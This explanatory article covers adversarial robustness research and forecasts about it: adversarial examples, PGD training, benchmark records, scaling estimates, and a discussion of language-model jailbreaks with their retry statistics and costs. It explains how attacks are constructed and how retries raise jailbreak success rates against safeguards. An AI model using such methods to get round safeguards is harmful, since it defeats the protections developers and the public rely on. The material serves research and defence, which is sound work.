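# Forecasts that adversarial robustness research would make AI safeguards reliable

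## What adversarial robustness means and how to score a forecast about it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately changes its input to make it fail. Researchers were studying how spammers evade filters by 2004. The field grew quickly after 2013, when a group from Google, New York University and elsewhere showed that image-recognition neural networks fail on pictures that people cannot tell from ordinary ones. Language models have a related weakness that now matters. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with making a biological weapon, but a person who finds the right wording can sometimes get the help anyway. Researchers have proposed remedies for more than a decade, and many expected, or at least hoped, that these would make models dependable. Whether they were right depends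 a good deal on what "robust" means.

### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that imperceptible changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. They named such altered inputs adversarial examples. To make one, they took an image and a wrong label, then searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label. They found such a change for every network they studied and every image they tried. They altered a series of pictures that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, had recognised correctly, and it labelled the altered versions "ostrich". Their figure magnifies the changes tenfold to make them visible.

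Random noise does far less damage than changes chosen to fool a network. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 (where pixel values run from 0 to 1) cut a small network's accuracy to zero. Noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs might be like the rational numbers, so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet close to virtually every test case.

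The examples also carried over between models. The group trained networks on two halves of the digit collection with no images in common. Images built to fool a network trained on one half, with the changes scaled up to size 0.1, fooled a network trained on the other half 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on their own model and use it on another whose workings they have never seen.

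### The terms

Much of the later work considered only changes too small to notice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a wider definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to make a model err. This includes an image that a spammer creates from scratch to get past a filter, even though there is no original for it to resemble.

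A claim of robustness means little without a description of the attacker. Security researchers call this description a threat model, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, sometimes with a cap on the number of tries. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle cryptographers adopted in the nineteenth century. For images, the altered version must usually lie within a set distance of the original, called the perturbation limit, or ε. Under one common measure of distance, no pixel may change by more than ε, and a typical value is 8/255, or eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale.

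Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. Ideally, an input would count as correct only if no permitted change could make the model get it wrong. Checking this exactly is usually intractable, so evaluators approximate it with search methods such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which looks for the worst change in many small steps. A reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can lower it.

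A defence has to be tested with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of that defence. Some defences stop standard attacks only by scrambling the signal those attacks follow, and the inputs that fool the model still exist. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender needs to show that no attack works but can only show that the attacks tried so far have failed.

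With language models, the research turned to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use, whether inside the model, like training it to refuse, or around it, like filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks and account bans. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on attacks against language models is making no progress. They say the new problem is harder even to state, because no ε limits how far a jailbreak may stray from some original text, and because whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, which evaluators often leave to another language model. They also report the opposite view, that the task has become easier because a model need only never produce certain outputs, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can break a harmful request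 into questions that look harmless one at a time.

The most serious jailbreaks are universal, meaning one strategy works on most prohibited requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI, defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas of misuse.

### Why a low average failure rate is weak protection

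An average error rate measures how a model performs on random inputs, but an attacker chooses the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate this with the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed reported some errors on ordinary test data, so this attack works against all of them, and many of the defences had raised that error rate. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in the paper itself. In his view, security depends on other things, such as whether errors are easy to find, repeat reliably and carry over to other models, and a defence that somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs can be worth having if attackers are common enough. The paper reports that one such defence beat an undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

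Random testing also misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A deliberate search can do much better. Gilmer and colleagues report that, on one artificial dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors in a model whose ordinary error rate was below one in a hundred million.

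Retrying makes matters worse. Suppose that each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1% and k at 300, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so the attacker gets through about 95% of the time. The attacker's chance of success reaches 50% at the 69th attempt. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the chance of success over 300 attempts to about 26%, but the attacker can get back to about 95% by making ten times as many attempts, or 3,000.

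A published success rate can depend more on the number of tries than on anything else. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study that reported 89% success for its own attack on Meta's Llama 2 and 31% for a rival attack. The study had picked the most promising of 392 sampled answers to each request for its own attack, but used a single answer for the rival. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. They then put 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88%, though with a different judge, and some of the requests were not clearly harmful.

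The formula shows how quickly small risks add up, but it is a poor guide to any particular system, partly because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose half the requests in a set succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 1%, yet 300 attempts at each request succeed on only about half of them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder version of this in jailbreaking data. For each request, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, that chance fell far more slowly for most models, because a small number of requests were very resistant.

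Attempts also resemble one another. Ten variants of one jailbreak trick amount to roughly one independent chance, so Timm and colleagues discount near-duplicates in their estimates. Both corrections help the defender, but skilled attackers succeed more often per attempt. When the FAR.AI team tested Grok 4.5 in July 2026, 63 of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques (about 6%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 combinations (77%) that experts had put together. Defenders also react by banning accounts and patching holes, so p may fall while the attacker is still trying.

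Some harmful projects need many successes, so a safeguard that often fails at a single step can still make success at every step unlikely. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic paper on filters for language models, supposes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. Over ten steps, the chance of getting one every time is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, which the paper describes as a simplification. The attacker's chance is also much higher if they can retry failed steps.

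### Four standards of success

A forecast of "robustness" can be right in one sense of the word and wrong in another. People have mostly used the word in four senses, and each needs its own evidence.

The easiest standard to meet is a gain on a fixed benchmark, meaning higher robust accuracy on a named dataset under a named limit. Anyone can check it, and Rando and colleagues regard robustness within such limits as necessary for security, though not sufficient. A small experiment by Gilmer and colleagues shows how insufficient it can be. They took the best defence of the time for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its own pixel limit, and drew a line at a random angle across the images. The median number of tries before the classifier made a mistake was six.

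Survival under adaptive attack is a stricter standard. A defence meets it when skilled people who know the defence try to break it within its stated threat model and fail. The verdict is always provisional. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated threat model does not break the defence. By that rule, the lines do not break the digit defence, and they count only against someone who expected it to make classifiers secure in general.

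Developers of deployed systems often need instead to make attacks take enough time or money to deter real attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by researchers from Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes how to estimate the effort an attack takes. Hired attackers try to get answers to a list of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent. The developer then compares that curve with an estimate of how long real attackers would keep trying. In the paper's example, the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000. If getting round the safeguards takes longer than the model's help would save, the safeguards have mostly worked. Timm and colleagues put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for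 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for an attacker who already has their tools. Whether such a cost is high enough depends on the attacker, since one that deters a lone novice may not deter a government.

Worst-case reliability means that a system does not fail catastrophically on any input that could arise. It is the relevant standard when even one failure is unacceptable. Testing against a determined adversary is relevant even where no adversary exists because, as Carlini and colleagues argue, a system that a powerful adversary cannot make fail is unlikely to fail by accident. But no number of failed attacks proves worst-case reliability, and high robust accuracy falls far short of proving it because it is an average over test inputs. A high attack cost doesn't prove it either, since a safeguard could take more money or effort to break than any real attacker would spend and still fail on thousands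 of inputs that none of them found.

### Forecasts, hopes and research bets

Few early researchers gave probabilities or dates for progress on adversarial robustness, and commissioned numerical forecasts came later, so one usually has to infer what researchers expected from their stated aims and choice of research. They usually worded their claims carefully. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that putting adversarial examples back into training "might improve generalization", and reported a test error below 1.2% on a small digit network, against 1.6% for a comparable network without such training. That result measured accuracy on ordinary digits, not resistance to new attacks. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), noted that others had taken first steps towards resistant models but had not yet succeeded while keeping the best accuracy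 on clean inputs. This describes progress towards an aim but doesn't predict when anyone would reach it.

Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, later wrote that the 2014 paper had treated small perturbations as a toy problem, easy to evaluate, in the "hope" that its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 they judged that this had not happened. The best methods optimised the benchmark more or less directly and did not seem to help under other threat models.

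*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) only proposes a research direction. It lists things researchers "could" try and suggests that systems hardened against adversaries "may" also cope better with rare accidents. It is hard to see what result would prove it wrong.

By contrast, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, made forecasts in the full sense, because their predictions could have failed and they counted how often that happened. From samples of 900 queries, they predicted how likely the most dangerous of 90,000 queries would be to draw out harmful information, then measured it. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the measured value in 86% of the misuse cases. The queries came from attackers who did not adapt, so the result is weak evidence about a determined opponent.

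A forecast commits its holder to some view of how likely an outcome is, while a hope leaves the likelihood open. Proposing a research direction implies only that the work is worth doing, which can be true at a 5% chance of success if success would be valuable enough. A failed hope is evidence about how hard the problem is, but only weak evidence about the judgement of the person who held it. Relying on a method, for instance by releasing a dangerous model on the strength of its safeguards, does imply confidence, and the method's record can count against that confidence. Pessimists' statements need the same careful reading because they hedge too. Rando and colleagues warn only that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress".

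## The case that adversarial training would produce robust models

Optimism about adversarial training began in 2014 with a simple explanation that networks fail on adversarial examples because many tiny changes to an input add up. If so, training networks on such changes might teach them to respond differently. By 2018 this idea had become a general training method, and a digit classifier trained with it had held up against about a year of public attacks.

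### Many small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy blamed linearity. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker moves every input by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every one of these moves pushes the total the same way. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by

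ε × m × n.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. If the weights average 0.01 in size and the attacker moves each input by 8/255 (about 0.031), the output shifts by about 0.96. Moving a single input that far would shift the output by only 0.0003. Random noise of the same size does little harm because the changes mostly cancel out, typically shifting the output by about 0.017 if the weights are all about equally large.

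"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) argued that popular neural networks, though not linear, are close to it because near-linear networks are easier to train. If so, a simple attack should work on them. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each input value on the network's error, and then shifts every value by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that raises the error. With ε at 0.25, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of images of handwritten digits. The theory would also explain why attacks carry over between models, since networks trained on the same task would learn similar weights and the same shift would raise the error in all of them.

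The explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along the fast-gradient direction than along a random one, and concludes that this falsifies the theory's basic assumption. The defence did not depend on the theory being right, though, because it only needed a way to produce attacks that took little compute.

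### Early training on one-step attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a network with equal weight on ordinary digits and adversarially altered ones, and kept generating new attacks against the current version of the network. Its error rate on fast-gradient attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, so the benefit came from choosing the changes adversarially.

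"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also gave a theoretical reason for hope. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer and enough units can represent any function as closely as one likes, including one that resists attack, which a shallow linear model cannot do. The paper noted that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function, and allowed that one might instead conclude that the model families then in use were "intrinsically flawed".

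*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported the first large-scale attempt at adversarial training, which gave little protection against multi-step attacks. It used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Against one-step attacks that changed pixels by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, the training raised accuracy from 27.2% to 74.5%, not far below the 77.6% the network scored on clean images. Against an attack that took many small steps within the same limit, it raised accuracy only from 1.8% to 3.0%. Some networks were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, because the attack had used the correct label to compute its step and the networks had learned to recognise the trace this left. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, but found that it took a lot of computation and saw no benefit.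 They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by writing down what a robust network would have to achieve, and only then chose an attack to train on. Their objective is

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an input and y is its correct label. L is the loss, which is high when the network, with parameters θ, gives the correct label a low probability. δ is the change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, in this case all those that change no pixel by more than ε. E is the average over the distribution of input-label pairs. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the most damaging permitted change for each input. In the outer part, the trainer looks for the parameters that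 minimize the average of these worst losses.

Mądry and colleagues trace the mathematics to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1939. In the 2018 conference version of their paper, they credit three papers from 2015 with applying it to adversarial examples, using weak, mostly single-step attacks. The formulation is attractive because if the loss is close to zero at the worst permitted point, it is close to zero at all of them. No attack within S can then succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

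### How PGD training works

Mądry and colleagues approximated the worst point with PGD, the same search that evaluators use to test a finished network. They followed these steps for each batch of training images.

1. Shift every pixel by a random amount within the limit ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
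3. Return any pixel that has gone past the limit to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Keep the original labels, and adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Then attack the next batch using the updated network.

If a pixel's original value is 100, the limit is 8 and the step is 2, the random start might put the pixel at 105. If brightening it raises the loss, the first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient then changes sign because other pixels have changed too, the next step takes it down to 106, a correction that a one-step attack cannot make.

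Step 5 might not lower the worst-case loss, because changing the parameters also changes the worst δ. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, implies that it does lower the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly here, so Mądry and colleagues relied instead on their observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

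### Two claims behind the optimism

The method could produce robust networks only if PGD found points nearly as bad as the worst one within the limit. For each of several test images, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random places within the limit. The runs ended at many points far apart from one another, but the loss at those points was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients (a "first-order" attack) would do much better than PGD, so a network that resisted PGD would resist all such attacks. They compared this to cryptography, which assumes that attackers have limited computing power. They acknowledged that much worse points might exist in isolated places that gradients do not lead to.

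The other claim was that larger networks could meet the harder objective. A robust classifier has to assign the same category throughout a small box around each image, which requires a more complicated boundary between categories. When trained on PGD examples, the smallest digit-classification networks assigned every image to the same category. As the networks grew, the loss under attack fell.

The evidence that larger models are more robust was weaker for photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories, making the layers ten times wider raised accuracy on clean images from 79.4% to 87.3%, but accuracy under the strongest attack only from 43.7% to 45.8%. This gave little reason to think that size alone would close the gap.

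### The results and the public challenges

Results for the wide CIFAR-10 network show how much the choice of training attack matters. All figures are accuracies, with perturbations limited to 8 out of 255.

| Training | Clean images | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On one-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

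On handwritten digits, the PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ran 100 steps from each of 20 random starts.

Mądry and colleagues then invited others to break their networks. They published the code but kept the trained parameters secret, so attackers had to build their attacks on other networks. In the digit contest, *MNIST challenge* (2017), the best listed entry reduced accuracy to 92.76%. In *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), no outside entry beat the organisers' own attack, which reduced accuracy to 63.39%. The organisers released the parameters in late 2017, giving attackers full access. By August 2021, attacks had reduced the digit network's accuracy only from 89.62% to 88.00%. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.71% by August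 2018.

This is good evidence for the conjecture about PGD, at least within the pixel limit. Outsiders who had full knowledge of the defence and every reason to find a much better attack gained less than three percentage points on either network. According to *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), a re-examination of defences from that period found that this defence was the only one white-box attacks had not broken.

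### What Mądry and colleagues predicted

Mądry and colleagues wrote that their ideas "chart the way towards machine learning models with guaranteed robustness", but in the next sentence they claimed only resistance to a wide range of attacks "that encompasses all current approaches". In the introduction they wrote that their findings suggest secure neural networks "are within reach", while in the conclusion they expressed "hope" that robust models "may be within current reach". They called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" and described robustness against well-defined classes of attacker as a stepping stone towards fully resistant models.

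The wording also differs between versions. The preprint's abstract describes a guarantee against "any adversary", but the conference version's abstract limits it to "a well-defined class of adversaries". For CIFAR-10, the preprint recommends larger networks, while the conference version recommends working out how adversarial training works and what could complement it.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" mostly expresses hope and proposes a research direction. Its nearest thing to a forecast is the belief that further work "will lead to adversarially robust networks for this dataset", meaning CIFAR-10. It gives no date or level of accuracy, so whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as robust.

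### Doubts at the time

Four months before the preprint appeared, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, compared existing defences to a game of whack-a-mole, since each closed some holes and left others open. They were especially critical of gradient masking, which hides the gradient that attacks follow. If a classifier reports only "airplane", with no probability, a tiny change to the picture leaves the output the same, so the attacker cannot tell which way to push. But the attacker can train a substitute model that has a usable gradient, attack that, and use the resulting images against the original. Goodfellow and Papernot reported that adversarial training, as then practised, accidentally caused some gradient masking. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), recounts how researchers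 had once thought such training robust even against attackers with full access to the model.

Results on CIFAR-10 largely answer the complaint that PGD training merely hides a network's gradients. If it did, attacks transferred from another model should do more damage than direct ones. They did less, leaving accuracy at 64.2%, compared with 45.8% under direct attacks.

Other parts of the essay were harder to answer. Goodfellow and Papernot argued that defence is difficult because a model must give good outputs for every possible input, and because nobody has good theoretical tools for describing the solutions to the attacker's optimisation problem. The PGD conjecture was an observation about a few networks and did not supply them. The essay also left open whether machine learning resembles cryptography, where the defender seems to have the advantage, or physical conflict, where it is far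 easier to build a nuclear bomb than a city that can withstand one. In a follow-up that June, *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) attributed the limits of existing defences to a lack of verification.

Goodfellow was still unsatisfied a year later, after seeing the new results. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a keynote lecture to security researchers, Goodfellow (2018) said that much depends on who moves first. The defender usually wins by moving second and training on the attacks, but when the defender moves first, the attacker can adapt. He considered this the main reason the problem remained unsolved. He accepted that the digit network was highly robust within its limit, but stressed that real attackers would not stay within it. His early hope of a simple, general solution had been disappointed, and he now favoured methods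 that do not train against a particular attack, because he thought they were more likely to generalise.

### Where the argument was weak

The guarantee covers only the changes in S, and S was chosen for convenience. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) attacked the digit network without the per-pixel limit. They kept the total change small instead, so a few pixels could change a lot. They built the attack using only three undefended networks, and it fooled the defended one on up to 99.8% of 1,000 digits. They argued that the digits still looked much the same, but the examples they printed came from a milder setting of the attack that succeeded 39.9% of the time.

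Enlarging S is not an easy fix. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network with a limit of 0.4 instead of 0.3, its accuracy fell to 11.35%, about what it would score by calling every digit a "1". No method could work at a limit of 0.5 or more, because the attacker can turn every image the same grey.

Training on several kinds of change at once helps less than one might expect. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a digit-recognition network on three kinds and got about 50% robust accuracy. They also proved, for a simple artificial task, that resisting one kind can mean failing against another. Each input in that task has one strong clue and many faint ones. Tiny changes everywhere can reverse all the faint clues, and one large change can reverse the strong one, so a classifier that relies on either type of clue resists one attack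 and fails against the other. Tramèr and Boneh note that real images need not be like this, but they also found milder trade-offs on CIFAR-10.

Handwritten digits were also an unusually favourable test. Almost every pixel is close to 0 (no ink) or 1 (ink). With a limit of 0.3, an attacker can raise a 0 only to 0.3 and lower a 1 only to 0.7, so a cut-off at 0.5 undoes the attack. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their digit network had learned such cut-offs. These cannot fully explain the network's robustness, because when they built the same tricks into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. But colour photographs have few such gaps between pixel values, so success on digits was a poor guide to results elsewhere.

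The evaluation also risked being circular, because PGD was both the training attack and the main test. Using more and longer runs of PGD lowered accuracy on digits from 93.2% (one run of 40 steps) to 89.3% (20 runs of 100 steps). The public challenges addressed most of this concern for attacks inside the limit, but could not address it for other kinds of change. Mądry and colleagues reported that their digit network also resisted large changes under a different measure of distance. However, they tested this with PGD, and Tramèr and Boneh later found that networks trained this way mask their gradients against attacks of that kind.

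The inner search also takes a lot of computation. Each PGD step needs another pass forwards and backwards through the network, so training with k steps takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured 127.5 hours for training with seven steps, compared with 17.7 hours for ordinary training. Training with a single step from a random start took 39.8 hours and gave similar robustness, though less against larger changes. The extra computation slowed research, but researchers could expect cheaper computing and better shortcuts to reduce the problem.

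A more serious problem appears in a short passage of the conference version, where Mądry and colleagues report that the wide CIFAR-10 network reached 100% accuracy under PGD attack on its training images but 45.8% on new images. The optimisation had worked, and the network was large enough to fit the harder objective, as they had claimed. But its robustness did not carry over to new images, and neither of their two claims was a reason to expect that it would. More data was one possible remedy, and the network that later topped the public leaderboard RobustBench, with about 74%, trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

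## What image-classifier robustness achieved against forecasts, 2017 to 2026

More training data helped raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017 to 75.28% in 2024, with perturbations held to the same limit of 8/255. The gain was large but slower than paid forecasters had predicted in 2021. Results on the other three AI benchmarks in their contest all exceeded the forecasts.

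### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes modified versions of PGD, and tries to keep out defences that rely on gradient masking. The fixed test makes scores from different years comparable, but stronger attacks could still lower them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review combined with a testing tool, cites an attack that outdid AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

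These were some of the main steps. The 2017 figure comes from PGD alone and may be slightly flattering.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 45.8% | Training on PGD attacks |
| 2019 | 59.5% | Extra unlabelled pictures |
| 2023 | 70.7% | Better synthetic pictures |
| 2023 | 71.1% | A modified network design |
| 2024 | 73.7% | A larger network and more synthetic pictures |
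| 2024 | 75.3% | An adjustment made after training |

Much of the gain came from more training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so from 2021 researchers used image generators to make more, up to 50 million at first. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used 300 million synthetic pictures to train their best network, the 74% entry on RobustBench. The training took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations.

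Another team then took a network of the same design, adjusted its internal features after training, and reached 75.28%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined all 98 CIFAR-10 networks that RobustBench listed for this limit and found that the 75.28% entry still ranked first in July 2026. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, but researchers may have stopped submitting to it, so the lack of newer entries doesn't prove that nobody has done better.

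The error rate under attack on the CIFAR-10 benchmark fell by more than half, from 54% to 25%, so by that measure alone the optimists of 2017 were right. But an attacker can still make the best network fail on one picture in four, so it is harder to say that CIFAR-10 now has the robust networks that Mądry and colleagues expected.

### The Hypermind forecasts

The clearest numerical forecast dates from August 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned predictions from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. Steinhardt recounts in *AI forecasting two years in* that the forecasters predicted the best performance on four benchmarks, including robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

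| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |

Only robustness fell short. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because it suggested that AI's capabilities were advancing quickly while its safety properties were not.

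The first round alone is weak evidence for that. The forecasters missed on robustness by 3.8 points, but the result lay inside their 90% interval, whereas the mathematics and exam results lay outside theirs. The robustness record passed the forecast 70.4% during 2023, so the forecasters were six to eighteen months too early, a modest error by the usual standards of technology forecasting.

The contrast with mathematics grew in later years. In 2021 the forecasters expected 21% accuracy on MATH by June 2023, 31% by June 2024 and 52% by June 2025, but the result in June 2023 was already 69.6%. Robust accuracy was about 71% in 2023 and, according to RobustBench, only about 75% when the contest ended in June 2025.

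Each benchmark in the contest had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over four years and 60 to 70 participants, or only about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's interface also capped how wide a forecast could be on some questions, so some of the intervals were probably too narrow. But low pay and narrow intervals don't explain why the forecasters were too pessimistic about three benchmarks and too optimistic about the fourth. Steinhardt also paid a separate group of experienced forecasters about $2,500 for predictions without the cap. They too underestimated progress in mathematics, and the 2022 result was already near the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

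Benchmark results rarely fall short of forecasts. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making foundation, published an analysis of 69 resolved questions from another AI forecasting tournament. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing hardware and the number of research papers.

### What more computation could buy

Gains on MMLU came mainly from larger models trained on more data. Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether scale could do the same for robustness. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came in seven levels of quality. One of the formulas they fitted to the results was

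L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

L is the loss on test pictures, a measure of error that combines performance on clean and attacked versions. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. Making the network larger shrinks the first term towards zero, and adding pictures does the same to the second. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic pictures resemble real ones, and E is higher when the resemblance is poor.

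The formula made good predictions at short range. It accurately predicted the losses for two sets of pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues had not used to fit it. It also implied that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. They tested this by training a 79-million-parameter network on more pictures, with the same total computation. The smaller network reached 71.59%, about a point higher than the old record.

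The paper predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited synthetic pictures of perfect quality. It estimated that humans also score about 90% on attacked pictures, and that a network would need about 10^30 operations to match them, or roughly 3,000 years of work for 25,000 leading AI chips of the time. That is up to a billion times the computation behind the paper's own record and, by the rule of thumb it uses for language models, about 25 million times what Meta needed to train Llama 7B, a small language model released in 2023.

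The long-range estimates are less reliable than the short-range ones. The largest runs used little more than 10^21 operations, so the estimate of 10^30 extrapolates across about nine orders of magnitude. The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a plain power law, which has no floor, to the results from one set of images, and it predicted a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations. Their two formulas with a floor gave 0.56 and 0.55 as the lowest loss attainable at any scale on the same kind of images. All three formulas fit the existing runs reasonably well, but their predictions differ at larger scales.

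The estimates also assume that training methods stay the same. The adjustment behind the 75.28% record gained about 1.5 percentage points without a larger training run, a gain the formula would not have predicted. This fits the paper's conclusion that meaningful progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better architectures, since scaling up the existing ones is impractical.

### Attacked pictures that people also get wrong

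A ceiling of 90% could mean that the formula was wrong or that some of the test pictures had become impossible to classify. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked pictures that their best network had misclassified, and three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label them.

The attacks had changed what many of the pictures showed. After an attack on a picture of a horse, for example, people disagreed with the label "horse". A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the right label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the labellers chose the same wrong category as the network, because the attack had in effect drawn a different object.

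The study gives two estimates of how many attacked pictures no longer fit their labels. The lower is 727 pictures, or 7.3% of the test set. The higher, about a tenth, comes from the average human error rate. The researchers assumed, without testing it, that people would label the remaining 7,371 pictures correctly, which would give an average human score of 90.46% on the whole set.

The estimate of human ability is weak because it relies on three labellers, all from the team that ran the study. CIFAR-10 pictures are also so small that people sometimes misread the originals. Still, the labellers did about 25% worse on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, so the attacks clearly removed information that people use. AutoAttack altered these pictures to fool the network, so the 90% figure does not measure how well people would resist an attack designed to fool them.

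A score of 100% was therefore never a fair target for this benchmark. But the invalid pictures account for only a little over a quarter of the network's failures. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The network still misclassifies about 1,900 pictures that people can mostly recognise.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

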